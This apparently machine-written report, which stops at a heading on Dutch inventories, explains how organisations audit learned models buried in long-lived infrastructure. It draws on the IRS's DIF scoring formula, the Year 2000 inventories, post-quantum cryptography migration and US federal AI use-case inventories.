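# Auditing AI components buried in long-lived infrastructure

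## What counts as a buried AI component

Many organisations run learned models inside systems they expect to keep for decades, such as tax-processing programs, laboratory equipment, railway hardware and data-centre management software. A buried AI component is a learned model, or a rule or score derived from data, that runs inside a larger system whose operators no longer see it as a separate part. If the component turns out to behave badly, or to come from a source that nobody would now accept, the operators have to find it before they can do anything about it.

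A model here means software whose behaviour comes from weights, which are numbers estimated from data. The smallest models have a handful of weights (statisticians call them coefficients), and the whole calculation fits on one line: score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ, where each x is a fact about the case and each w is the weight estimated for that fact. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them.

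The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a small model called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, since 1971. It scores every individual tax return by how much the tax owed would probably change if an examiner checked it. The technique dates from 1936 and is a simple linear classifier, as *The IRS is watching you* explains. The IRS fits the formula to the results of examining a representative sample of returns. *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that DIF had supplied 45 percent of the field examinations of individual returns that one IRS division closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2018. The IRS had last updated the documents that govern DIF's development in May 2014. It had not compared the method with alternatives for about 13 years, and only a few staff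 had access to the details. The IRS still knows DIF is there, and a small laboratory checks a sample of its scores, but an organisation with no inspector general could easily lose track of a less important formula.

The systems around such components are often old too. A legacy system is an old system that is still needed but has become hard to understand or change. Companies keep legacy systems mainly because they support core business and are risky to replace, according to *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026). In *Information Technology* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, identified the eleven federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were between 23 and 60 years old. AI models change over weeks, compared with years for physical systems, according to *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026).

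Eight of GAO's eleven systems use outdated programming languages, the best known of which is COBOL, the "common business-oriented language". It was first released in 1960 and still runs on mainframes, the large central computers that process payments, payrolls and benefits. Business Today's *COBOL the 66-year-old program that's running world's biggest banks* (2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, the US Social Security Administration and the IRS among the organisations that run critical systems on it. Nobody knows how much COBOL there is. IBM cites an estimate of 250 billion lines in production, and Business Today cites one of 800 billion. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) shows that the often-repeated claim that 95 percent of cash-machine transactions pass through COBOL comes from companies whose business depends on it. A single bank's count of its own code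 is more reliable. Bank of New York Mellon reported 112,500 COBOL programs in 2012, totalling 343 million lines.

Technical debt is future work created by a design choice that saved effort at the time. Programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, and Loeb (2026) recounts in *New Initials, Old Issues* how this led to the Y2K problem. Models also create technical debt. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) describes a 50-line rule of thumb turning into a series of training, monitoring and retraining programs, each of which can fail.

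Provenance is the record of which data, parent models, people and steps produced a model. An audit is an examination of a system against a stated standard. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, sort auditors by access. An organisation's own teams usually have "white-box" access, to the model's internals and training process. Outside researchers usually have "black-box" access, meaning they can send inputs and look at outputs. Regulators and trusted third parties tend to fall somewhere between. An internal team has white-box access only if its organisation has the model, which is often not the case.

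### Held, vendor-embedded and provider-served models

A held model is one whose weights or coefficients the deploying organisation stores and runs itself. In an invented example, an analyst at a water company trained a model in 2019 to predict which pipes would burst and saved the weights on a company server, where the program that schedules repairs reads them every night. Anyone with access to the server can open the file, test the model on any case and replace it. The company is responsible for the repair schedule, but it may not know which pipes were in the training data, because the analyst has left and the file doesn't list them.

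A vendor-embedded model sits inside a purchased product or device, and the buyer can use the model but not inspect it. In another invented case, a railway buys cameras that are mounted under its trains and grade cracks in the track. The manufacturer can inspect the grading model unless it bought the vision software from another company. It can also change the model, though the railway may be able to delay an update. The railway is still answerable to its passengers and regulator for a crack the cameras miss. In the European Union, the manufacturer may be liable too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to the makers of defective components and software.

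Buyers do not always know that they have bought a model. The IRS pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI to do it.

A provider-served model runs on its provider's computers, and customers can use it only by sending requests over a network to a model name. For example, a housing office might have a program that sends each incoming letter to a language model under the name "sorter-2" and files the letter under the heading it returns. The office can see what it sent and received, and it can reword its instructions or switch to a different model name. The provider sees and controls the rest, including which weights the name "sorter-2" refers to next month. If a letter is misfiled, the tenant will complain to the office, which has to respond.

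Whether the deployer alone should answer for a failure is disputed. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that liability can fall on whoever controls the layer where the failure happened, and that naming the deployer as the system's owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it does not control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a deployer may honestly not know about a risk. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves or do not know that they have created one, and some risks appear only when parts from several suppliers work together.

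These arrangements can be nested, which leaves organisations knowing even less. The railway's camera might send its images to a model hosted by a provider with which the railway has no contract. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" to describe how an organisation can see little of the supply chain beyond the parties it has contracts with. *Position is Power* (2025) gives a small example in which each organisation between a language model and its user can add standing instructions that alter the model's behaviour, but can see only its own instructions.

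### Four ways a component becomes a problem later

A model's performance can decay because the world changes after its data are collected. To find unreported income, the IRS built a companion formula to DIF from tax returns for 1974 and updated it with returns for 1985. According to the IRS, one of its research offices asked for a refresh in 1998, when the newest data were 13 years old. Data that old do not prove that the formula had got worse, but they are a good reason to measure its performance.

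Sometimes people discover a fault that was there from the start. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica applied a new test to the unchanged tool and argued that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS met a different standard, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can conflict when nobody has settled what counts as fair.

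A component's data or supplier can also become unacceptable while its outputs stay just as good. In the invented railway, a court might rule that the camera maker had no right to its training images, or a government might bar the maker from public contracts. Accuracy tests would reveal neither problem, so an auditor would need to know the component's provenance.

Lastly, the context of use can change. The IRS developed one model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to choose audits for suspected noncompliance. GAO said that the IRS should list these as separate uses, since each may carry its own risks for different taxpayers. The IRS disagreed, arguing that the goals were similar. GAO objected that a single entry makes the model harder to check, but it did not report that the new use had caused any harm.

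The cause of a problem strongly affects which past decisions should be reopened. If the component was faulty from the start, every past decision is in doubt. If it decayed or its use changed, the doubt begins at a later date, which an investigator has to establish. If the problem is an unacceptable supplier, every past decision may still be sound.

### Hard cases

A regression score typed into a COBOL table decades ago counts as a buried AI component, even if nobody who uses it would call it AI. In an invented example, a bank hired a statistician in 1987 to analyse its old loans, and a programmer entered the results in a table: 14 points for owning a home, 9 for five years in the same job, minus 6 for certain postal districts, and a loan for anyone who scores at least 20. A rule against lending to children comes from a law that a reader can check, but nothing in the program explains the 14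 points. Their only justification was a set of loans from the 1980s, so the table can go wrong in all four of the ways above.

A component counts if its rules were derived from data rather than written by people from their own judgement. The IRS's 1963 computer system would not count, because its criteria for selecting returns drew on examiners' experience. DIF, which replaced that approach, would count because it was derived from data.

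Official definitions of AI differ from the one used here, and some have changed. GAO reports that US federal agencies had to include all regression models in their AI inventories in 2023 but not in 2024, although the *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) also states that no system is too simple to qualify. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) nearly reverse the definition used here. They include early medical expert systems, which apply knowledge that doctors supplied, but exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, such as linear and logistic regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression falls within the law when it helps decide who receives public assistance.

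According to *AI Act AI system definition and insurance*, the Commission's guidelines treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only "basic data processing". That may be a sensible way to limit a law's reach, but for anyone looking for faulty components, long use is a reason to check a system, because the people who built the oldest scores have retired.

A clinical formula inside laboratory software is a less clear case. Suppose a laboratory's software estimates kidney function from a blood measurement and the patient's age. The formula counts if researchers fitted it to patients' data and the staff read the estimate as though the machine had measured it. A unit conversion does not count, because it holds regardless of the data. A fitted clinical formula may be easier to trace than the bank's table, because its inventors may have published it, but the laboratory still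 has to find out from the vendor which version its software runs.

Program code that an AI wrote is not a buried AI component if no model runs when the code does. Engineers can read the code to see what it does and test it, and it will keep working unchanged if the model that wrote it disappears. Its origin is still worth recording, because if a coding model turns out to have made the same mistake repeatedly, its users will want to know which programs it wrote. Federal reporting will not provide this information, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lets agencies report "generating code using AI" as one collective entry, without listing what the tools produced.

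The exclusion has a limit that matters for old systems in particular. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent migrating two modules of a company's legacy business software, and the IRS has tried AI tools that read its old code and draft modern replacements. An agent that translated the invented bank's loan program would presumably copy the table along with everything else. The 14 points would still count as a buried AI component, even though the code around them would not and the program would look new.

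A vendor can also introduce a buried component by switching on a feature in an update. Suppose a council's case-management software starts using a learned model to rank the cases in each officer's queue. The model counts as soon as its ranking affects which case an officer opens first, whether or not the council asked for it. Because burial depends on what the operators know, the component is no longer buried once the council notices the ranking and records it as a separate part with an owner.

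### What has to happen next

If the invented bank finds out what its table does to applicants from those postal districts, it has four tasks. First, it has to trace the table by finding every program that contains a copy or uses the score, and by establishing where the numbers came from. Second, it has to re-evaluate the score on present-day applicants, by present-day standards. Third, it has to replace the table with a better score or remove it, without breaking the programs that use its output. Fourth, it has to correct its past decisions by working out whom it has wrongly turned away because of the table since 1987 and what it owes them.

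## Finding every affected system: the Year 2000 inventories

The bank's first task, tracing every copy of its table, has a precedent on a far larger scale. In the late 1990s, organisations worldwide searched their systems for one fault in how computers stored dates, with a deadline of 1 January 2000. Y2K, short for "year 2000", refers to both the fault and the work of repairing it.

### Two missing digits

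In 1999, a program that stored years as two digits correctly calculated the age of a person born in 1950 as 99 − 50 = 49. A year later, the same program calculated 00 − 50 = −50. According to Loeb, the program might then carry on because nothing important depended on the age, store −50 as a real age and corrupt a database, or stop working. Programmers could rarely predict which would happen, so someone had to check each system.

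Date failures could occur long before midnight on 31 December 1999, because a program could fail whenever it handled dates on both sides of a century boundary. One that calculated 30-year mortgages would have run into the problem in 1970. The US National Research Council describes a case from the late 1960s, when power engineers in Uruguay wanted to predict the flow of a river from records that went back to 1890. Their database had room for only two digits of the year, so they made up a code for the older years, with 01 standing for 1890.

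Official standards helped to spread two-digit years. *FIPS PUB 4, Calendar Date* (1968), a US federal standard, prescribed a six-digit format for dates that agencies sent to one another and encouraged them to use it internally. In this format, 1 July 1967 became 670701. ANSI X3.30, a national standard from 1971, also allowed two-digit years. Loeb notes that agencies could use four-digit years when their data covered more than one century, and that X3.30 permitted two-digit years only in certain circumstances. But the six-digit date was the normal form, and it was hard to abandon because an agency that switched to four-digit years on its own would send its partners dates that their programs could not read.

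Loeb identifies *What's the Date?* (1971), by the computer scientist Robert Bemer, as the first published warning of the Year 2000 problem. The article appeared in a Honeywell journal that had adopted the standards' order of year, month and day. Bemer advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years, and in 1979 he wrote that a program "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000".

The National Bureau of Standards replaced FIPS 4 with *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988). According to the National Academies, the new version strongly recommended four-digit years for data that agencies exchanged. The passage they quote calls the bureau NIST, a name it didn't take until later in 1988, so the recommendation may be a later addition. In any case, most organisations thought converting their data would cost far more than the threat justified. In November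 1998, less than 14 months before the deadline, NIST issued a further revision, *FIPS PUB 4-2, Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange* (1998), to prevent confusion about which format agencies should use.

### The method of 1997

Federal agencies took their method from the General Accounting Office (GAO) guide *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), which divides the work into five phases. In the awareness phase, an agency's executives learned about the problem and appointed someone to run the programme. In the assessment phase, the agency listed its systems and decided which ones to repair. It converted, replaced or retired those systems in the renovation phase, tested the results in the validation phase, and put the repaired systems into service in the implementation phase.

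The assessment phase contains most of what a search for AI components could borrow. GAO wanted each agency to inventory all its systems. Each entry had to name the business process that the system supported, its owner, its hardware and programming languages, and its interfaces, the connections through which it exchanged data with other systems inside and outside the agency. The entry also had to record whether the agency had adequate documentation and source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit. A program without source code may work well, but nobody can safely change it. GAO told agencies to mark such items as non-repairable and plan to replace them. The search also had to extend beyond the computer department, to telephone switches and the systems that ran buildings.

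GAO doubted that agencies had enough time, money or skill to repair everything, so it asked them to rank their systems by how each one's failure would affect the agency's work. Agencies had to convert or replace mission-critical systems, should do the same for systems that supported important functions, and could leave marginal ones until later. The expected date of failure also mattered, because a system that calculated several years ahead would fail before one that only printed the current date.

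A repaired system could still receive bad dates from an unrepaired one. GAO therefore told agencies to notify every outside organisation they exchanged data with, and to write small programs, called bridges and filters, that converted dates arriving in the wrong format. Agencies also needed a plan in case a partner sent invalid data or none at all.

GAO described a four-level testing scheme from IBM as an example. Unit testing covers a single program, integration testing covers several related programs together, and system testing covers all the parts of an information system. In acceptance testing, staff run the whole system on live operational data, preferably on separate machines so that a mistake does not damage the real records. GAO expected validation to take more than a year and possibly use over half of the budget. It estimated that even then, formal testing finds only 80 to 90 percent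 of software errors, and the rest are found in operation. Most makers of packaged software did not disclose their source code, so GAO advised agencies to read the warranties as well as test the products. It also suggested running old and converted systems side by side in some cases, which is useful when replacing AI components too.

Finally, agencies needed contingency plans, such as manual procedures for paying benefits if a computer failed. The National Academies count 52 key processes in the guide, and only two concern these plans. In 1998 GAO published a separate guide to contingency planning.

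### What the search cost

By the end of August 1997, half of the 24 largest federal departments and agencies had finished their assessments. The other 12 accounted for about 70 percent of the estimated cost of the federal effort, so counting agencies made progress look better than it was. GAO wanted repairs finished by the middle of 1998.

As the work went on, the cost estimate rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $3.8 billion that August, $5.0 billion in May 1998 and $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). The Treasury, which includes the IRS, raised its estimate from $318.5 million to $1.9 billion. The Department of Health and Human Services' estimate rose twelvefold, from $90.7 million to $1.1 billion.

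Part of the increase came from agencies' plans to spend emergency funds on new personal computers and network equipment, rather than from finding more faults. They would presumably have bought some of this equipment anyway. Nine of the 24 agencies had not tracked their actual Y2K spending separately up to 1998, so the cost of the search itself cannot be worked out from the totals. The first estimate was still too low by a factor of nearly four, even though the fault and its repair were well known. An organisation that sets a budget for finding its AI components before it has looked for them is likely to underestimate the cost too.

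The share of the agencies' mission-critical systems that could handle the new dates rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent by December 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of the lessons learned.

### Why the Air Force stopped counting machines

The National Research Council interviewed US Air Force staff about their part in this effort. The study covers only one organisation but is unusually detailed about where an inventory can fail.

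The Air Force, like most organisations, began by listing its technology and asking whether each item was "compliant", meaning able to process dates correctly in both centuries. For products it had bought, it asked the vendors. Staff at one base collected stacks of test results from manufacturers, all ending with a disclaimer that the manufacturer did not confirm the product would keep working after the date change. Other vendors refused to say yes or no because they feared being sued. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that protected organisations from liability for inaccurate statements about Y2K made in good faith.

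Unclear ownership was another difficulty. Nearly everyone in the Air Force used networked computers, but people tended to look after their own part and assume that someone else was responsible for the rest. When the researchers asked Air Force staff at a workshop to say who set information technology policy, every participant gave a different answer.

The worst faults were in the connections between systems. Suppose two working systems exchange dates, and the staff who maintain one change its date format during Y2K repairs. The other then misreads the dates, although nobody has changed it. An inventory that lists systems one at a time could mark both as compliant. According to the National Academies, the only sure protection was for the people who ran connected systems to understand the connections and coordinate their changes.

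The Air Force began by listing its machines and asking which were at risk. It later listed the missions it had to carry out and asked which systems each one needed. By early 1999 its official plan described this as a shift from systems to missions. Many organisations made the same change and put an operations manager in charge instead of a technical one. Starting from missions shows which omissions would matter, although it doesn't produce a complete list of systems.

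### Embedded chips

From about 1997, much of the public worry moved from mainframes to embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps, medical devices and other machinery. Some contained clocks, and their owners could not edit the software. Kopp (1999), in *Embedded Systems and Y2K*, explained that the fault could be in the clock chip, the code that reads the clock, shared libraries of date routines or the application itself. The device handled dates correctly only if every one of these levels did. If the levels fail independently, the probability that the device works is the product of the probabilities for each level. With four levels and a hypothetical reliability of 99 percent each, that is 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent.

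Kopp also pointed out that many embedded systems don't need the date, and that many others use it only to label their logs. Logs wrongly dated 1900 are a nuisance for a factory, but its valves still open and close.

The Air Force put everything that might contain a date on its inventory, including traffic lights and the railway crossing outside a base's main gate. One staff member said there were 1,000 times more infrastructure items than computer systems. Computer staff complained that the search for chips distracted them from what they considered the main problem, the data their systems exchanged.

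In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasts put the failure rate of embedded chips at 2 to 3 percent. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001 percent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), so the forecasts were at least 2,000 times too high.

A random sample could have exposed the error much earlier. If testers find no failures among n randomly chosen devices, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 devices, that limit is 0.1 percent, far below the forecasts. Sampling would not have found the rare chip that could shut down a chemical plant, so the owners of dangerous equipment still had to check it item by item. But with the sampling results, everyone else could have stopped inspecting devices such as traffic lights.

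### The repair that expired

The thorough repair was to store years as four digits, which often meant converting whole databases. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for reading them. The programmer chose a cut-off p, known as the pivot, and the program then interpreted a two-digit year y as follows:

- if y is less than p, the year is 2000 + y
- otherwise, the year is 1900 + y

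With a pivot of 20, the program reads 19 as 2019 and 20 as 1920. The repair works until the pivot year, when the original fault returns.

The Senate committee warned about this in February 2000 and added that two systems with different pivots would misread each other's dates. With pivots of 20 and 50, for example, one system reads 30 as 1930 and the other as 2030. Programmers often placed the pivot around 2020, perhaps expecting someone to have replaced the system by then. O'Gara (2020) cites a New Scientist estimate that 80 percent of the computers repaired in 1999 used windowing.

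Some of these repairs stopped working on schedule. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) relays New Scientist's report that a wrestling video game stopped working at midnight on 1 January 2020. Splunk, whose software looks for errors in other computer systems, found the same kind of fault in its own product in November 2019 and sent customers a fix.

It is doubtful that Y2K caused the best-known failure from that week, when New York's parking meters began refusing card payments, although many reports blamed it. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) traced the failure to an anti-fraud setting that the operator had not updated. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* (2020) observed that the payments had stopped on 2 January, whereas a Y2K-type date fault should have appeared a day earlier.

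Windowing is a very clear example of technical debt, because the programmer could have written down the exact year in which the fix would stop working. Anyone who closed their inventory in 2000 lost the record of where the windowed dates were.

### Was the money wasted?

The Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, and the highest worldwide estimate the Senate committee cites is $500 billion. Very little went wrong. A Pentagon system for processing satellite intelligence failed and did not fully recover until 3 January. Wind-shear alerts, which warn pilots of sudden changes in the wind, failed at eight sites for about two hours. By mid-February, 872 senders had submitted at least 50,475 Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly because health-care providers had not upgraded their systems.

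Some people concluded that the threat was never serious. In *Y2K*, the economist John Quiggin argues that most organisations should have waited and repaired faults as they appeared, a policy called "fix on failure". He makes an exception for mission-critical systems that depend on exact timing. His main evidence is that schools, small businesses and whole countries that did little also had few problems. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate committee's 1999 report, found that more than 90 percent of doctors' offices had yet to address the problem. Many may have caught up during the next ten months, but there was no wave of failures among those that did not.

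Defenders of the spending reply that those countries had done more than outsiders knew. Italy did not appoint a Y2K coordinator until late 1998, but when he contacted the main utilities, they told him they had already solved the problem. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, explains that multinational companies had been working with the utilities for some time, apparently without telling the government. According to an article in The Conversation, software makers also distributed their patches worldwide, so customers who had done nothing benefited from other people's work.

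Starting late was also much cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, reported that repairing business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. Automated tools later cut the cost to a few cents. Early starters had published what they learned about embedded systems, so late starters could go straight to the few kinds of equipment that were vulnerable.

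In other places, operators worked around real faults. Fossil-fuel power stations in Russia and Ukraine had Y2K problems in their automatic systems, so staff ran the plants by hand. Many countries set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

The failure counts are also unreliable. Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, told Congress that the US reporting system had concentrated on incidents that disrupted services, and that private companies did not have to report anything. Even less information came from abroad. The Senate committee found 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, that had reported no incidents to the international centre's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according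 to the Deseret News.

The Cooperation Center's own spending index weakens one of the defenders' arguments, the Center's claim that countries spent roughly in proportion to their dependence on computers. The index already adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, yet it runs from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a gap that needs another explanation. Cheaper late repairs and overspending may each account for some of it.

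Settling the dispute would require knowing what would have happened to the same systems without the repairs. Comparing countries cannot show this, because the low spenders had fewer computers and benefited from the high spenders' work, and nobody counted their failures properly. Their experience is very weak evidence of what an unrepaired American benefits system would have done.

The comparison is more useful for judging the last items on the list. If countries that never opened up their traffic lights had no trouble with them, richer countries probably gained little from opening theirs, and the measured failure rate of chips supports the same conclusion. Quiggin, who sat on the board of an organisation that mainly produced official reports and had no critical date systems, recalls advice to check even its microwave ovens. But a software engineer who replied to his article remembered finding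 faults in laboratory systems that would have affected a pathology service for millions of patients in Queensland. Both accounts are anecdotes, though easy to believe. Quiggin accepts that repair was a success for large organisations with critical systems, so the disagreement is about how far down GAO's ranking it was worth checking and repairing systems.

The Senate committee defended the spending on different grounds, saying that the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had made a smaller effort too risky. That can be true even if much of the work proved unnecessary. However, the committee was judging an effort it had helped to drive, and Quiggin was judging his own prediction. As he notes, almost no peer-reviewed research has weighed the costs of the work against its benefits.

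### Does the method carry over to AI?

The Y2K inventories found a hidden fault in millions of old systems. The case for using the same method to find buried AI components depends on four features of Y2K that AI shares only in part.

Programmers knew what Y2K faults looked like, so they could search source code for dates and the calculations that used them, and eventually they had accurate tools for this. Some AI components also leave traces that a search can find, such as a file of weights on a server or a call to a provider's network address. A search would not find the invented bank's table, because 14, 9 and −6 look like any other numbers in a COBOL program. An AI coding agent could read every program and flag tables of unexplained numbers, which would help a good deal with software the bank holds itself. For bought products, the bank would have to ask the vendor, and the Air Force's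 stacks of disclaimers suggest that the vendor might only send a disclaimer.

Auditing AI models is also harder because finding one doesn't show that anything is wrong with it, so the auditor still has to test it. In the Year 2000 work, a programmer who found a two-digit year in a calculation that crossed the century had already found the fault.

The deadline also mattered a great deal, because every organisation faced the same date and nobody could postpone it. The Cooperation Center credits this, along with countries' dependence on one another, for the unusual willingness to share information. Buried AI components go wrong at different times and for different reasons. One loses accuracy gradually, while another becomes unacceptable when a court rules against its maker. A provider that retires a model does set a date, but only for its own customers. Without a shared deadline, an executive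 choosing between an AI inventory and a new product can always postpone the inventory.

Without a common date, the components are less likely to fail all at once, but Quiggin's policy of repairing faults as they appear still works only if people notice them. An age of −50 is obviously wrong, and a crashed payroll program produces complaints within hours. But an applicant who scores 19 when a fair table would have given 25 receives an ordinary rejection letter, with no sign of the error. Y2K faults could also go unnoticed when a program stored a wrong but plausible value, but with a badly fitted model this is the normal case.

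Y2K programmers also knew the repair before they began. They might disagree about whether to use four-digit years or windowing, but nobody disputed that a person born in 1950 turns 50 in 2000. The same repair worked in thousands of programs, which is why tools could make it so cheap. The invented bank has no agreed repair. It could delete the points for postal districts, fit a new formula to recent loans or go back to human judgement, and each choice would approve different people. The dispute over COMPAS shows that experts can disagree about what a correct score would be.

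A Y2K tester could check in advance how a system would handle the date change. Kopp describes setting up an offline copy of the system, moving its clock forward to 31 December 1999 and watching it for several days. A model has no setting that does the same. A tester can run the bank's table on old or made-up applications, but next year's applications do not exist yet, and the applicants' finances may differ from anything in the records. If a provider serves the model, the customer can't even make the offline copy.

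The parts of GAO's method that don't require knowing the fault still work for AI. An organisation can record each system's owner and connections, mark the parts it cannot repair, warn its data partners and plan for a failure without knowing what will fail. Ranking systems by their importance to the mission also works, and is probably more valuable for AI because nobody can check every component for every possible fault. A Y2K team could test a four-digit date, record the result and move on. But auditing AI has no natural end, because an entry that says a model performs well may be wrong a year later.

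These objections largely don't apply to Loeb's essay, which uses Y2K to think about AI, because it doesn't propose reusing the inventories or depend on a common deadline or a known repair. Loeb argues that people worried about AI should pay less attention to the end of the world and more to the small, money-saving choices that build AI into banking, telecommunications and energy. People who never touched a computer in 1999 still depended on date formats that others had chosen decades earlier, and people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it in the same way.

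Loeb asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years, but he does not suggest a candidate or give an example of an AI component that has failed inside infrastructure. He rightly calls Y2K a challenge that was "successfully met", but much of that success was due to a shared deadline and a known repair, so it is not a reason for comfort where those are missing.

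### Outdated cryptography as a middle case

Another search, for encryption that quantum computers could break, is now under way and falls between the Y2K and AI cases. Much of the encryption that protects payments, software updates and private messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve them quickly. Organisations therefore have to find every system that uses the vulnerable methods and move it to "post-quantum" ones.

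Engineers know what the fault is and can often search for it, since programs usually call encryption methods by name and many network connections reveal which method they use. Old devices with the method built into a chip are harder to find, as embedded chips were in the 1990s. Engineers also know the repair, since NIST published three replacement standards in August 2024, in the same FIPS series that once prescribed two-digit years. They can test whether two systems still communicate after the change without waiting for a quantum computer.

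But nobody knows when a large enough machine will exist. Governments have set target dates but can change them. The harm may also start before the machine exists, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the replacement will take and z the number of years until someone has the machine. If x + y > z, the organisation is already too late to protect some of its data. Nobody can measure z, but each organisation can estimate x and y and use their sum to decide which systems to replace first.

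Part of the Year 2000 reasoning still applies to buried AI components, although they have no known deadline and present other unknowns too. An operator may not know when a model will have to come out, but can often estimate how long removing it would take and how much harm it could do in the meantime. A language model that sorts a housing office's letters might take a week to replace, while a crack-grading model sealed inside a railway's cameras might take years, so the railway should start planning for its removal while the model still works.

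## What present-day AI inventories record and miss

In its Y2K guide, GAO told agencies to begin by listing all their systems. Several governments now publish lists of the AI they use, and auditors have checked some of them.

### Uses, models and parts

People use the word "inventory" for several kinds of record. An inventory of uses lists each purpose for which an organisation uses AI. An inventory of models lists each model, with its version and where it runs. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts of a piece of software. For a model, these parts include its training data and any older models its developers built on.

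A hypothetical housing association downloads a public language model, Base-A, trains it further on old correspondence and names the result letters-3. It uses the new model to sort tenants' letters and decide which repairs are urgent. Researchers later discover that Base-A underrates the urgency of messages written in poor English. The bill of materials for letters-3 shows that it was built from Base-A, so it may have the same fault. The inventory of models shows which server letters-3 runs on. The inventory of uses shows that the model affects repairs as well as letters, and lists the manager who can stop each use. With only the inventory of uses, the association would know that it used AI to rank repairs, but not that the AI was built from Base-A.

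The AI inventories that governments publish mostly list uses. The IRS defines a use case as the application of AI to a particular business need, and GAO notes that one use case may involve several models. One model can also serve several uses, so nobody can infer the number of models from the number of entries.

### The US federal inventories

A 2020 executive order required US agencies to list their AI uses. Under the first guidance, agencies had to give at least a name, a contact, a summary, the stage of development and whether the public could see the entry. They did not have to say which model they were using.

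GAO's December 2023 review of the results covered 23 agencies, of which 20 had reported a total of 1,241 AI uses for fiscal year 2022 and three had reported none. Only five of the 20 had given complete information for every use. The stage of development was missing for 346 uses (28 percent), so a reader could not tell whether the AI was running. For another 151, agencies gave answers that were not among the options, such as "FDA approved". Nine agencies listed a total of 277 research projects that they should have left out, and the State Department later removed 15 entries that were not AI.

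Those figures describe mistakes in the entries agencies submitted but don't show how many uses the agencies left out. The Small Business Administration, one of the three that reported nothing, published its first inventory in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The inventory listed seven uses, all in early development, so the agency may have had nothing to report in 2022.

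The inventories have grown quickly. Reported uses at 11 agencies that GAO compared rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The latest government-wide inventory, from April 2026, covers 56 agencies and lists 3,611 uses, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About half are in operation or on trial. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both new uses and better reporting, and also from NASA.

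Agencies must test and monitor uses they classify as high-impact, and must give people a way to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally, counts 445 such uses, only 16 of which have an appeal process. For each safeguard, it reports that roughly seven in ten agencies gave no information. An agency that left a field blank may still have the safeguard, but the blank leaves auditors nothing to check.

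In its 2026 review of the IRS, GAO also looked for AI uses missing from the agency's inventory. The auditors checked the entries for empty fields and inconsistent dates, then read other IRS documents and interviewed the officials responsible for uses that seemed to be missing. The inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, and more than a quarter had no information about how the use would benefit the agency. The IRS had also hired contractors to provide several AI tools for building criminal cases, but these were not in the inventory.

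The IRS's first list, reported in August 2022, had 10 AI uses. GAO found 43 others that had begun by then but did not enter the agency's internal inventory until 2023 or later, so the first list held fewer than a fifth of the uses now known to have existed. Some of the 43 may have been exempt from public reporting, and officials blamed part of the delay on changing definitions of AI. Even so, a tool for spotting disloyal or careless insiders, which the IRS began working on in November 2022, did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

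The oldest uses in the inventory date from 2008, so the inventory either omits the 1971 scoring formula DIF or records it under a much later date.

The public sees even less than auditors do. In December 2024, the IRS had 107 AI uses in its internal inventory and published 49. The Justice Department acknowledges that its public inventory is incomplete because the law restricts what it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

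### The Dutch count

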